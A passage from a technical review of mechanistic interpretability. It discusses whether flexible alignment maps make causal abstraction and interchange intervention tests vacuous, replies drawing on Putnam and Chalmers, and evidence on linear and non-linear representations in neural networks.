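This makes a perfect score impossible in the four-input network. Inputs 1 and 4 both have the answer yes, so the first numbers of their hidden states are both 1 and add up to 2. The algorithm requires the answer no when we swap V from input 1 into input 4, and also from input 4 into input 1. Neither of the new first numbers could then be positive, but they would still have to add up to 2. Inputs 2 and 3 lead to the same contradiction with the signs reversed. At least two of the 16 swaps must therefore fail, so no linear map can get an IIA above 87.5%.

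The restriction is weaker in a larger network. The equation still holds for the hidden states, but later non-linear layers can turn those states into answers in complicated ways. A rotation of a very long hidden state also has millions of adjustable angles, which helped DAS make a randomized LLaMA output "Yes" and "No". Limiting the map to rotations blocks the theorem's construction but doesn't exclude every false pass. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues later proved that linear maps can produce false passes when the hidden states form sufficiently separate clusters, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

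Limiting the map also requires an assumption about how networks store information. A researcher who uses only rotations may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, but one who allows any invertible map will find the variable whether or not the network uses it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They found no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and recommend linear maps only where researchers have reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly.

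## Perfect scores on untrained and incapable networks

A map would do little harm in practice if nobody could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps by gradient descent. They used networks that had learned their tasks, networks that had failed to learn them, and networks with random weights. They scored each map on swaps held out from training.

### Three kinds of map

The least flexible map in the comparison is the identity map, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, so each variable must be assigned to individual neurons. A greedy search picks those neurons one at a time, adding the one that most improves the fit. The next most flexible map is an orthogonal matrix, a rotation that may also include a reflection. This is the linear map DAS usually uses, and allowing reflections doesn't make it more flexible.

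The third map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet. It is a neural network in its own right, built so that every step can be undone. Each of its layers splits the hidden state into two halves, u and v, and computes

u′ = u + F(v)  
v′ = v + G(u′)

F and G are small ordinary networks, and neither needs to be invertible. Suppose u is 2 and v is −3, F squares its input, and G gives 1 for inputs above 10 and 0 otherwise. Then u′ is 2 + 9 = 11 and v′ is −3 + 1 = −2. To recover v, we subtract G(11) = 1 from v′, which gives −3. To recover u, we subtract F(−3) = 9 from u′, which gives 2. A RevNet with more layers, or with wider networks for F and G, can transform the space of hidden states in more complicated ways, so depth and width control its flexibility.

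Training works as in DAS. All the experiments on language models, including the search for good settings, took only about 30 hours on a single GPU.

### Hierarchical equality at every layer

In their main experiment, Sutter and colleagues repeated Geiger and colleagues' 2023 test. Each item was four random numbers, and the network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. After training, the network got more than 99% of inputs right. Sutter and colleagues gave each variable 1, 2 or 8 of the 16 coordinates. They fitted each map to 1.28 million swaps, tested it on another 10,000, and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

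The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA for the verdicts on the two pairs was high in the first layer but fell substantially by the third, much as it had in 2023. With a ten-layer RevNet, it was close to 100% in all three layers. The earlier results had seemed to show where in the network the verdicts were, but the RevNet's scores were too similar across layers to show this.

The third layer is the most revealing because the network has little left to do after it. It takes one weighted sum of the 16 numbers for "yes" and another for "no", and the larger sum decides the answer. Suppose both pairs match in the base and both differ in the source, so the answer to each is yes. If we swap the first verdict in either direction, one pair counts as matching and the other as differing, so the algorithm's answer becomes no. With a linear map, the network's answer can't become no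 in both directions, because the two swaps change the sums by equal and opposite amounts, as in the four-input network.

The same problem arises when only the first pair matches in the base and only the second pair matches in the source. If each pair matches half the time, the problem affects a quarter of all base-source combinations, and at least half of those swaps must fail. No linear map can therefore score above 87.5% on swaps of one verdict at the third layer, whatever the network has learned.

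A RevNet can exceed that limit only by computing part of the algorithm itself. The algorithm's last step checks whether two intermediate results are equal, but the network has only a weighted sum left after this layer, and a weighted sum can't compute equality. When the swap combines a result from the source with one from the base, the RevNet has to compare them as it translates the new coordinates back into neuron activations. The low linear score at this layer was therefore informative, because it reflected the network's inability to make that comparison after this layer.

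The verdicts were still easy to read from the third layer. Sutter and colleagues found that the closest states of inputs with different verdicts were about 0.015 apart on average across seeds, compared with about 0.0003 for the closest states overall. That separation was large enough for a flexible map to use.

### The algorithm that kept failing

Interchange intervention accuracy for the algorithm that carries the first item forward stayed near 50% under all three kinds of map. With one-layer RevNets, widening the map or using more coordinates made no noticeable difference. The RevNet probably lacked the capacity to recover the item.

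Results from earlier in the network's training fit this explanation. Sutter and colleagues found some alignment with the first-item algorithm during the first half of training, especially at the third layer, but it faded during the second half. A network that has not yet learned to ignore the items' identity presumably retains more information about it, which a map can use.

Like rotations, the RevNet accepted the two-verdict algorithm and its one-verdict variant but still rejected the third algorithm. If the explanation is right, though, the rejection depended on the RevNet's size, and a larger one might have given a different result on the same network.

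### More than 80% before any training

Untrained versions of this network answer about half of the inputs correctly, which is chance level. Sutter and colleagues fitted alignment maps to the first layer of such networks, and the most flexible RevNet reached an IIA of over 80% for the two-verdict algorithm. This was the best of five attempts, but it is far higher than luck could produce on 10,000 test swaps.

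As they define the network, its first hidden state consists of 16 weighted sums of the 16 input numbers. With random weights, these sums are a scrambled form of the input. The network has not compared any items yet, so the RevNet itself has to unscramble the numbers and compute whether the items match. It then has to produce hidden states that the remaining random layers turn into the right answer.

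Less flexible maps scored lower at first and improved as the network learned the task. In the trained network, a RevNet scored higher when it was wider or had more coordinates for each variable. In untrained networks, later layers were easier to align than earlier ones. With linear maps on trained networks, earlier layers were easier to align, so in both cases it isn't safe to conclude that the algorithm happens in the best-scoring layer without knowing how much the map contributes.

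### Networks with a known algorithm

In a trained network, it is hard to say that a high score is wrong, because nobody knows for certain which algorithm the network follows. A second task let Sutter and colleagues get around this. The input has six items in three pairs, and the answer is yes if the middle pair match and at least one of the outer pairs match too. Two algorithms give this answer:

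- And-Or-And checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, and whether the middle and last pairs both match. It answers yes if either check succeeds.
- And-Or checks whether the middle pair match, and whether at least one outer pair match. It answers yes if both checks succeed.

They are equivalent by the distributive law of logic, in the way that ab + bc equals b(a + c).

On networks trained in the ordinary way, linear maps favoured And-Or. In the later layers, And-Or-And dropped towards 50%, the same score a swap that did nothing would get. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, both algorithms got almost perfect scores. With one-layer RevNets, And-Or-And came close to 100% even when the map was narrow, while And-Or never reached 100% at the second layer at any width. Sutter and colleagues tentatively suggest that the network might store the variables of And-Or-And in a non-linear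 form, whereas anyone who trusted the linear maps would have picked And-Or.

They then built networks whose algorithm was known. They used interchange intervention training, the 2022 method that adjusts a network's weights until swaps succeed, to make one set of networks follow And-Or-And and another follow And-Or. They assigned each variable 12 of the 24 neurons in the second layer. All of these networks solved the task almost perfectly. The table gives the approximate IIA at that layer.

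| Algorithm built into the network | Kind of map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Identity or linear | 100% | 75% |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | 100% | almost 100% |
| And-Or | Identity or linear | 65% | 100% |
| And-Or | RevNet | 100% | 100% |

The simpler maps identified the right algorithm both times, but the RevNet, oddly, fit both algorithms both times. Suppose a network follows And-Or-And. In one base input, only the first pair match, and in another, no pair match. Both of the network's checks fail on both inputs, so its two variables have the same values on both inputs. To test And-Or, we swap in the result "match" for the middle pair. The output for the first input should change to yes, because its first pair also match, and the output for the second should stay at no. The network's built-in variables can't distinguish these cases, so the RevNet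 must have used traces of the first pair's result that remain elsewhere in the hidden state and that the built-in algorithm never uses.

This is the paper's clearest false pass on a capable network, because the network's algorithm was fixed in advance. Training had placed the variables in separate neurons, the easiest arrangement for a linear map to find, so the result doesn't show that linear maps would do as well on ordinary networks.

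### Language models that cannot do the task

For language models, Sutter and colleagues used a task called indirect object identification, with sentences much like those in the dispute over illusory directions in GPT-2. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, the position signal from that dispute, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. The model only has to choose between the two names, so guessing would score about 50%.

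They tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In each model, they swapped half of the coordinates at a layer around the middle. Only the two larger models learn the task by the end of training.

All four models reached an IIA of 100% with random weights. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training, but they could still be aligned with the algorithm, though their scores were lower than before training. Sutter and colleagues think the scores may drop because the hidden states of very small models come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes them harder for the map to separate. If so, a trained model can score lower than a random one for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

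They repeated the test on five more versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random start. One version never learned the task, yet the map still reached 100% on it. Another learned the task, but none of the maps they tried could be aligned with it. They attribute this failure to poor training of the map, whose settings they had not tuned extensively. Anyone relying on the scores alone would have picked the wrong one of these two models as the one that could do the task.

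Low scores are also hard to interpret because IIA often stayed low for a long time during the maps' training and then jumped. In the run for the untrained 31-million-parameter model, which lasted about 7,800 steps, the loss was flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then fell suddenly. A researcher who stopped after 5,000 steps would have reported that the algorithm didn't fit.

### How much flexibility the map needs

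Pythia's developers released copies of each model from many points in its training, so Sutter and colleagues could compare maps of different flexibility as the 410-million-parameter model learned. The model itself starts to get the names right around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA over the course of the model's training |
|---|---|
| RevNet with 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |
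| RevNet with 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet with 1 or 2 layers | Reaches 100% later in training |
| Linear map | Follows the model's own accuracy and comes close to 100% only at the end |

A plausible cause of the dip is an early phase of training in which a language model's predictions mostly reflect how common each word is in general. If the model largely ignores the context at that point, a map has less information to work with and less influence over the model's output.

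With the eight-layer RevNet as the alignment map, a model with random weights scores practically the same as one that has mastered the task, so the score can't distinguish them. But the flexibility needed for a high score falls as the model becomes competent. One natural reading is that the model gradually learns to compute what the map had to compute at the start.

Sutter and colleagues lean towards the view that the model stores the variable linearly, because the linear map followed the model's ability most closely. But they say that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also point out that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned some of the task as well. Nor does the experiment justify allowing only linear maps, since a two-layer RevNet also distinguishes the trained model from the random one, with a perfect score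 on the trained model and a lower score on the random model.

### What the map supplies

Most of these results do not follow from the theorem. Its conditions don't hold for the untrained networks and the small Pythia models, which don't solve their tasks, or for the equality task, whose inputs are uncountable in theory. Sutter and colleagues also found their maps by ordinary training on a limited number of swaps, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such training will succeed.

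In other respects, the experiments do not establish the theorem's claim about "any algorithm". They test six algorithms across three tasks, and each is a reasonable way to solve its task. Trying to fit a deliberately absurd algorithm would have tested the claim more directly. One of the six failed throughout on fully trained networks, and the untrained equality networks did not reach 100%.

The perfect scores on untrained language models still show how much a map can contribute. A model with random weights has no learned procedure for a swap to uncover. The map must therefore extract the order of the names from the source and the names themselves from the base, then produce a hidden state that makes the model rank the correct name higher.

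Even so, the fully trained 410-million-parameter model may well keep track of which name came first, and the nearly perfect linear score is some evidence that it does. The RevNet's 100% adds nothing to that evidence, because it would have scored the same if the model had learned nothing.

### Sentences with new names

In the main experiment, the training and test data shared no sentences but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for the two sets, they could no longer align the largest Pythia model with random weights, even with RevNets of 8 and 16 layers. The fully trained model still reached 100% with a RevNet and a reasonably high score with a linear map. Unlike the original test, this one distinguished the trained model from the random one.

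They conclude that success on the random model may depend on the map having been trained on the same names. That makes sense, because random weights give the names nothing in common. To make such a model output "Kristi", the map has to produce a hidden state that happens to raise the probability of that word, and learning to do this for "Juana" doesn't help. A trained model that can copy names in general has a mechanism that the map can also use for new names.

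However, testing on new items doesn't always expose a false pass. The items in the equality task are random numbers, so practically every item in the test swaps is new, yet the untrained network scored over 80%. A flexible map can learn one rule for whether two items are the same and apply it to any items. Holding back names exposed the false pass on the random Pythia model, probably because the map had to learn something separate about each name.

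Sutter and colleagues ran the test with new names only on the 410-million-parameter model, before and after training. The two small models would have been a harder case because, after full training, they encode a good deal about names in general. A map fitted to one set of names might therefore carry over to another, even though neither model can identify who received the mango.

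## August 2025: the reply that implementing an algorithm is not yet explaining

Philosophers had been arguing about a similar result since the 1980s. Many of them held that having a mind means running the right program, which only makes sense if there are facts about which physical systems run which programs. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system runs every program of a simple kind. In an August 2025 paper, since revised, Geiger, Harding and Icard read Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. They accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless.

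### The rock and the wall

Putnam's programs are finite-state automata. Such an automaton is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table gives the next state. His example alternates between two states, A and B. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, applies the argument to a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Outside radiation keeps changing the rock, so its exact physical state never repeats, and the seven minutes give seven different states, s₁ to s₇. If a stands for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b for "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. This matches the automaton's sequence if a counts as A and b as B. The same method works for any other table and any other object.

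A rock doesn't take inputs and give outputs, so Putnam made a more limited claim about automata that do. He argued that any system with the right outputs for its inputs runs every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. This is close to the 2025 theorem, which also covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network. Putnam thought his argument defeated the idea that minds are programs, because if the right behaviour is enough for running any program that produces it, calling minds programs adds nothing to calling them behaviour.

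Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim with less detail. He said the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block this conclusion. He was more bothered that nothing is a 0 or a 1 by its physics alone, because somebody has to treat it as one.

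### What Chalmers demanded

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched a single run. An automaton's table also covers states that never came up between 12:00 and 12:07. A system implements the automaton only if it would reliably have moved to the right next state from any of those states too. If something had jolted the rock at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that Putnam's list doesn't contain.

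Some philosophers doubted that unrealised possibilities should matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim that covers only the states an automaton passes through in one run over a limited time. Interchange interventions fit Chalmers's view on this point, since they test what the network would have done if part of its state had been different.

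Chalmers then found that Putnam's argument was surprisingly easy to repair. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. This system implements every automaton without inputs, including the transitions that never occur. Automata with inputs are only slightly harder. If the system also records its inputs, each possible sequence of inputs leaves it in a different state, and we can match each of these states to the one the automaton should have reached.

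This means that a machine that outputs 0 for every number implements one that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way, provided the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs. Chalmers found this counterintuitive, but he saw no easy way to avoid it as long as each state of the automaton is a single label with no parts.

He therefore moved to combinatorial state automata, in which each state is a list of components. A rule determines each component's next value from the whole previous list. To implement such an automaton, a physical system needs a separate region for each component, and every combination of component values has to lead to the right next combination. The two-verdict algorithm for hierarchical equality has roughly this form, with the two verdicts as components. Combining one component's value from one run with the rest from another is, in effect,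 an interchange intervention.

Keeping a record of inputs in each component no longer works. A component that holds only its own record can't respond when we replace one of the others, although the automaton's rules usually require it to. Each component would have to copy the contents of all the others at every step. With three components, the system would triple in size each time, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers was satisfied that no real system could meet his criteria for implementation this way. He still thought that such a system, if it could exist, shouldn't count as an implementation, and he left it to others to find the condition that would exclude it.

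### How the 2025 theorem meets the demand

Sutter and colleagues' construction combines both tricks. Their condition that different inputs give different hidden states serves the same purpose as Chalmers's record of inputs. Their map then makes every new coordinate identify the whole hidden state by itself, the strategy that made Chalmers's imaginary system grow explosively. Their network doesn't have to grow because the proof uses real numbers, and a single number with unlimited digits can carry as much information as the whole hidden state.

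Because the theorem covers swaps of any variables, it also holds for changes that never happen on an ordinary run, which Putnam's argument about the rock does not cover. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the theorem probably defeats all of philosophers' earlier causal definitions of implementation if there are no restrictions on the map.

However, the theorem's coordinates don't meet one of Chalmers's conditions. He wanted each component to have its own physical region, but each coordinate depends on the whole layer. Chalmers had warned that if a component's value can come from "an arbitrary global mapping", the components are no longer independent, and an automaton with parts becomes as easy to implement as one without parts.

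That condition also excludes rotations, so if we kept it, hardly anything DAS has found would count as an implementation. Chalmers himself suspected that the condition was too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves its variables around and can store two of them in the same place at different times. He left open how far one could relax it without letting in false implementations. Deciding which alignment maps to permit raises much the same question for neural networks.

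### Why they accept the unrestricted notion

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. Somebody has to choose that class, so their view has a little in common with Searle's complaint. Once the class is chosen, though, whether the network implements a given algorithm depends only on the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard consider two ways to rule out the largest class of alignment maps, which would be the obvious response to the theorem. One is to insist on "natural" physical states, and the other is to start from an independent theory of what a network's internal states represent. They think both would require something beyond their view of causal explanation, on which explaining an outcome means knowing what would change it.

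An unrestricted map fully meets that standard. With the map, someone can set one variable of the algorithm, leave the others alone, and get the output that the algorithm predicts. Setting two variables has the same effect in either order. The reply therefore leans toward accepting even the unrestricted version as a minimal definition of implementation. It also compares the theorem to results showing that any agent that does a certain task well must contain some matching internal structure. Researchers usually present those results as good news, even though the results don't establish where the structure is or what form it takes.

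This control is real, but it doesn't necessarily teach us anything about the network. In the four-input network used earlier to illustrate the proof, the map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Someone with a printed copy of those answers could use a light switch to make a lamp display them just as reliably, without learning anything about how lamps work.

### What an explanation has to do

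Geiger, Harding and Icard share some of this unease. They return to their circuit in which D₁ holds the first verdict, D₂ holds the final answer, and nothing depends on D₁. Many people feel that this circuit doesn't really implement the two-verdict algorithm, even though an invertible map makes every swap succeed. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this feeling to our standards for good explanations and keep the definition of implementation unchanged.

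According to the reply, a causal abstraction would seem to be enough if we only wanted to understand one network, at one moment, on a fixed list of inputs. But researchers almost always want more. They see a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what it does elsewhere and how it will change with further training. Tasks such as summarising a text also have no exact boundary, so no list of inputs covers them.

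They illustrate this with a child who has solved the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she does this by deciding whether each pair matches and then comparing the two answers, she should also be able to solve it with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. She only has to apply the same comparison to the arrows. If she fails, we would conclude that she never had the general algorithm, or that the internal state we took to mean "same" only meant "same face".

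A network can pass a test like this only if its own processing represents the new objects where the map locates the variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is unlikely when the map doesn't fit the way the network works. They expect better results from variables stored in the form the network itself uses, and they cite an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

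The same circuit can illustrate further learning, although the paper doesn't work through this case. Suppose the circuit is given a new item, 2, and wrongly treats two 2s as different. The input is (2, 2, 1, 1), so the right answer is yes. D₁ is 0, and D₂ is also 0 because of the same mistake, so the output is no. The contrived map reads the second verdict from whether D₁ equals D₂. Since they are equal, the circuit on this reading got the second pair right and the first pair wrong. The obvious repair would then be to teach the circuit that 2 and 2 are the same.

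Suppose that training corrects D₁ and leaves D₂ as it was. The output is still no, because it only copies D₂. D₁ and D₂ also now disagree, so the map implies that the circuit has misclassified the pair (1, 1) as different items. In a circuit that computed each verdict separately and then compared them, the one correction would have been enough.

A defender of the map could rightly reply that "correcting the first verdict", properly translated, means changing D₁ and D₂ together. But training changes the circuit's actual parts, and it may not change these two together. This is why Geiger, Harding and Icard say that predicting how a system will adapt requires knowing something about how it learns.

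### How well the reply holds up

One of their supporting remarks is too strong. They write that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the changes to the network that the theorem guarantees, and that these "could not even be learned" with reversible networks (RevNets). This is true only for the algorithm that carries the first item forward. For the other two equality algorithms, and even for language models with random weights, Sutter and colleagues learned maps that scored at or near 100%.

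So we can't assume that contrived maps are too hard to find. The reply then depends on the claim that they fail to generalise, and the evidence for that is mixed. The map for the random Pythia model failed on new names, but the one for the untrained equality network still worked on new items, so new items of the same kind are not always a hard enough test. Geiger, Harding and Icard have harder tests in mind, with new kinds of objects or a network that has trained further. Their paper contains no experiments, so the claim that contrived maps would fail those tests is still a conjecture, though a plausible one.

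Sutter and colleagues similarly write that generalisation should play a crucial role in causal abstraction analyses, because it separates a real understanding of a network from memorised patterns. The two groups mainly disagree about how to describe the problem. Sutter and colleagues consider causal abstraction vacuous if the map has no limits, while Geiger, Harding and Icard think the claims of implementation are true but may explain very little.

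In practice, this reply concedes most of what the theorem was meant to show about interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, subject to the theorem's other conditions, then an IIA of 100% with an unrestricted map adds nothing once we know that the network solves the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that implementation "is not enough" when we want to understand behaviour we haven't observed. If the map is restricted to rotations, the score is still informative, because many algorithms fail. But even then they would want to see predictions. They worry that a method such as DAS could find a variable that exists only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it, and they think this risk grows as the methods become more powerful.

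Their view also implies that the explanation with the highest IIA may not be the best one. Suppose a network follows the two-verdict algorithm except on one pair of items, which it wrongly treats as the same. Strictly speaking, it implements a different algorithm that includes this exception. Yet the simpler algorithm may be more informative, because it lets us call the exception a mistake, and because the network, if it later improves, will probably move closer to that algorithm. A more flexible map or a more complicated algorithm could raise IIA by fitting the mistake, but make the explanation worse.

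The reply doesn't supply a rule for choosing the class of maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard see some reason to favour linear maps, but they expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. They also suggest looking for simple and general algorithms, since both people and neural networks tend to generalise in ways that favour short descriptions. This helps with choosing an algorithm, but it doesn't address the theorem's main trick of pairing a simple algorithm with an enormously complicated map.

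A researcher who follows this advice would pick a class of maps, fit one, and then check whether the algorithm predicts anything new. This procedure is workable, but the evidence for the choice of map must come from the later predictions, not from the score that the map was fitted to achieve.

### A false pass without a flexible map

Restricting the map may not be enough. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a false explanation that doesn't require a clever map. A small model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. An intermediate variable X₃ copies X₁, and the output copies X₃, so X₂ has no influence on the output. But we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

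The proposed algorithm is a chain of three variables, in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. The map reads Y₁ from X₂, Y₂ from X₃, and Y₃ from the output. If we run the model on (0, 0) and force X₃ to 1, the output becomes 1, just as the algorithm predicts when we force Y₂ to 1. The other interventions on X₃ work too, so swapping its value between the two inputs gives an IIA of 100%. But anyone who accepted this explanation would think that X₂ determines the output, so they would predict 0 on the input (1, 0), when the model actually outputs 1.

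Each part of this map reads off a single variable, so the map would pass even the strictest limit on flexibility. One new input is enough to show that the map is wrong, which supports the standard that Geiger, Harding and Icard propose. The post's author argues that the explanation is wrong even on the two original inputs, because it gives the wrong cause. The author believes that the definition by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues has the same weakness, and suspects a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction.

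One commenter answered that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. For any abstraction valid on n inputs, we can invent a second model that behaves the same way on all of them but differently on input n + 1. The author agreed, found this unsurprising, and said that interpretability researchers should think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

Another commenter wanted to keep explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs, since networks often learn mechanisms that usually work but break on adversarial examples. The commenter argued that such an explanation should state its condition, which here is x₁ = x₂. The author replied that adding the condition would make the predictions correct but wouldn't make the abstraction a good account of the mechanism.

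Stating the condition at least shows the source of the problem. If X₁ and X₂ are always equal, reading Y₁ from either gives the same value, so no test on those inputs can favour either label. Changing X₂ alone would distinguish the labels, but it would produce an excluded input. Trinley and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem with pronouns, and had to build new examples on which the mechanisms gave different results.

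## Whether networks store variables in a form that linear maps can find

Allowing only linear maps blocks the theorem's construction, but whether that restriction is justified depends on how networks actually store their variables.

### Three hypotheses about encoding

Sutter and colleagues describe three positions. The privileged bases hypothesis is that each variable has its own neurons, so the researcher only has to pick the right ones. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, such as individual neurons with unusually extreme values. The linear representation hypothesis is that each variable occupies a linear subspace, meaning a set of directions in the space of hidden states, which a linear map can turn into separate coordinates. The non-linear representation hypothesis is that a variable may take any form, so finding it may require an arbitrary invertible function.

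Each hypothesis allows everything the previous one does. Finding a thousand linear variables therefore wouldn't count against the non-linear hypothesis, which allows non-linear variables but doesn't require them. To justify using only linear maps, researchers need the much stronger claim that every variable is linear, which a single non-linear variable would refute.

### Small networks that store order as size

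Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) reported such an exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single hidden state, to repeat a random sequence of up to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30. The hidden state at the end of the input has to hold the whole sequence. Networks of every size learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of test sequences without a mistake.

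The obvious algorithm has one variable for each position in the sequence. Csordás and colleagues used a version of DAS to look for a separate set of directions for each position, and counted a swap as successful only if the network then produced the entire expected sequence. They also tried an algorithm whose variables are pairs of neighbouring tokens. After both algorithms failed on the smallest networks, they designed the intervention in the last row of the table.

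| Numbers in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map, one variable per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear map, one variable per pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing a token at the size that marks its position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The small networks store a sequence roughly the way a decimal number stores its digits. Suppose a network stores the sequence 3, 7, 2 as 3.72. It can output the largest part, 3, then subtract it and read 7 from the remaining 0.72. If the base holds 3.72 and the source holds 5.81, swapping the middle item should give 3.82. But the number is a single coordinate, which a linear map can only rescale, so a swap copies either the whole sequence or nothing. A non-linear map could split the number into its digits.

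In the real networks, each token has its own direction, and the length of the vector along that direction shows the token's position. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network peels off the largest layer to reach the next. To replace the token at position j, they computed

h* = h + s_j ∘ (e_new − e_old), with s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

Here e_old and e_new are learned vectors for the two tokens, and s_j scales them at position j. The values g, γ, β and b are also learned, separately for each number in the hidden state. Fixing γ and β at 1 reduced accuracy at size 64 from 87% to 21%.

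This is fairly convincing evidence of a non-linear encoding. The intervention has one vector per token and a simple rule for position, so it can't store a separate change for each of the 270 combinations of token and position. DAS also succeeded on equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as input, so small size alone doesn't explain why it failed on these. Before designing the intervention, the researchers had looked at the network's gates, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden state. In the small networks, the gates closed gradually and together, as this explanation requires, while in the largest ones, individual gates shut sharply at different positions.

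It is unclear how far this extends to language models. An onion representation suits a network that reads its memory in a fixed order, but not one that must retrieve any item at any time. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, because they store many features in a limited hidden state, but they did not test this.

### Why a linear map can find a circle

Linear maps can find circular representations, which are a better-known challenge to linearity. Suppose a network places the four seasons in a plane, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). If the base is spring and the source is summer, copying only the first coordinate gives (0, 0), which doesn't represent any season. Copying both gives (0, 1), which is summer. The variable is stored along two directions, and a rotation can select both.

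Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found real circles of this kind for days and months. They asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29, and both did better on months. The researchers reduced the hidden states at the day's token to the five directions in which they varied most. Within those, they fitted a linear probe that placed day k at

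(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

They then moved the base's point on this circle to another day and replaced everything else in the hidden state with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state did, so two directions carried nearly all the information about the day that the model used. GPT-2 also has these circles but got only 8 weekday questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

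Engels and colleagues state that their features are linear in the sense that a small linear subspace contains them, but non-linear in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Only the first sense matters for an alignment map.

Numbers on a helix are a similar case. A simple helix gives the number n the coordinates n, cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10), so it makes one turn every ten numbers. The helix is curved, but it lies entirely within a three-dimensional subspace. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported a helix for numbers in 2025. According to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), they intervened on it much as Engels and colleagues had on the circle.

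Feucht and colleagues found the wave-like parts of such a representation with linear probes. For each period T, they trained one weighted sum of the hidden state to match sin(2π(a + b)/T) and another to match the cosine, training only on ordinary addition problems such as 6 + 8. They could then use the same probes to steer Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked only when they made the features ten times their usual size, which suggests that later layers also use something else.

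The probes gave further evidence that Llama doesn't add by going around the circle. At the last token, the circle for the answer did not appear until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition at layer 18.

### Curves, and what lies between the points

Wurgaft and colleagues studied more complicated curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions about days, months, letters and ages, averaged the layer-28 hidden states for all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities. The table shows how strongly distances between hidden states correlate with distances along the curve of outputs.

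| Concept | Distance along the hidden-state curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Moving the hidden state along the curve from Monday to Thursday took the model's answers through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between non-adjacent days and sometimes raised the probability of unrelated words.

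These results are weaker evidence against linear maps than they seem, because an interchange intervention never stops partway between two values. It copies in a value that the network produced on a source input, and the straight and curved paths between two days have the same endpoints. Wurgaft and colleagues also reduced the hidden states to 64 dimensions before fitting the curve, so a linear subspace contains all of it. Their experiments changed only the model's answers, and they left the intermediate variables of an algorithm, which DAS usually looks for, to future work.

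Curved concepts may be harder for methods that look for one direction at a time. According to Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a sparse autoencoder can represent a curved concept with a compact group of features whose directions together span the whole curve. It can also use features that each cover one stretch of the curve. Swapping a single feature would then miss most of the variable, even if a few directions span the entire curve.

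The space between the points may not represent anything the model uses. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. When they moved Llama's hidden state around the ring at layer 2, the output changed in seven steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. The output changed smoothly only when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked.

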